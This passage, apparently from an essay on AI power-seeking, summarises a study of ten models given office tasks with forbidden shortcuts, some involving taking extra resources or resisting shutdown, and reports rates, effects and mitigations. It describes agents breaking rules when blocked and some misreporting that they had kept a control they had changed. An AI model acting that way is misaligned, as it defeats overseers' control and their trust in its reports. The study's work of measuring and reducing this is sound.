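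Tarsney answers Thorstad's question of degree by saying that the argument doesn't need power-seeking to be nearly universal, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't defend the assumption that real agents' goals will resemble random ones, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train agents whose goals don't. Also, one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way.

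### What models do when a shortcut would help

Researchers can test a less extreme version of the question by checking whether an agent breaks a rule when doing so would help it finish its task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts involved taking extra resources or resisting a shutdown, and others were ordinary breaches of procedure. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to discover it while working.

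Each task came in eight versions. The baseline forbade the shortcut but left the official procedure available. The others changed whether someone was watching, how clear the rule was, how much success mattered, whether the rules permitted the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official procedure could work. Each model attempted every version of every task three times, for 168 samples per model and 1,680 in all. Software checked what the agent had actually done.

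The agents took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, each taking it in about 17% of their samples. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

| Change | Compared with | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure can't succeed | Baseline | +15.7 |
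| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rule vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Success critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added | Success critical | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut no longer useful | Permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Agents were clearly more likely to take the shortcut when it was more useful. When the official procedure was open, they completed 98.9% of the tasks, so the shortcut could add very little to their chance of success, and they took it in 1.9% of runs. When the procedure was blocked, the shortcut was the only way to finish, and they took it in 17.6% of runs. The calculation with u predicts an increase, since blocking the procedure reduces what an agent can achieve within the rules to almost nothing. But an agent that cared only about finishing would have taken the shortcut in far more of the blocked runs.

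Stressing the importance of the task had no visible effect. An agent that weighs the value of success against the cost of breaking a rule should break it more often as success becomes more valuable. The models may not weigh the two this way, or the wording of the prompt may not have led them to value success more. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, because it had only 210 samples of each version and most versions produced few shortcuts.

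The records contain little sign of long-term planning against users. A closer review confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official procedure first. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done, for example by reporting that they had respected a control they had changed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat these inaccurate reports as proof of deliberate deception, but the reports are a reason not to rely on a model's own account of whether it followed the rules.

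Simple measures reduced shortcuts in a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. When the official procedure was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples. A reminder of the policy, a clear limit in the prompt, or an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18. An agent that can report being stuck has an acceptable alternative to failing or breaking the rule.

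*Instrumental Choices* varied how much success mattered, but not how much work the goal required. The Factorio tests included fixed targets and an open-ended instruction to build the largest possible factory. Most models invested little even under the open-ended instruction, but the two kinds of test also differed in other ways. A direct test would keep the task, tools and rules the same and ask for ten results, then 1,000, then 100,000, then as many as possible. Researchers could compare the resources the agent acquired with the best amount for each goal. They could then repeat the test with some of those resources off limits, to find out whether a larger goal makes an agent more willing to break a rule or only more willing to invest within the rules.
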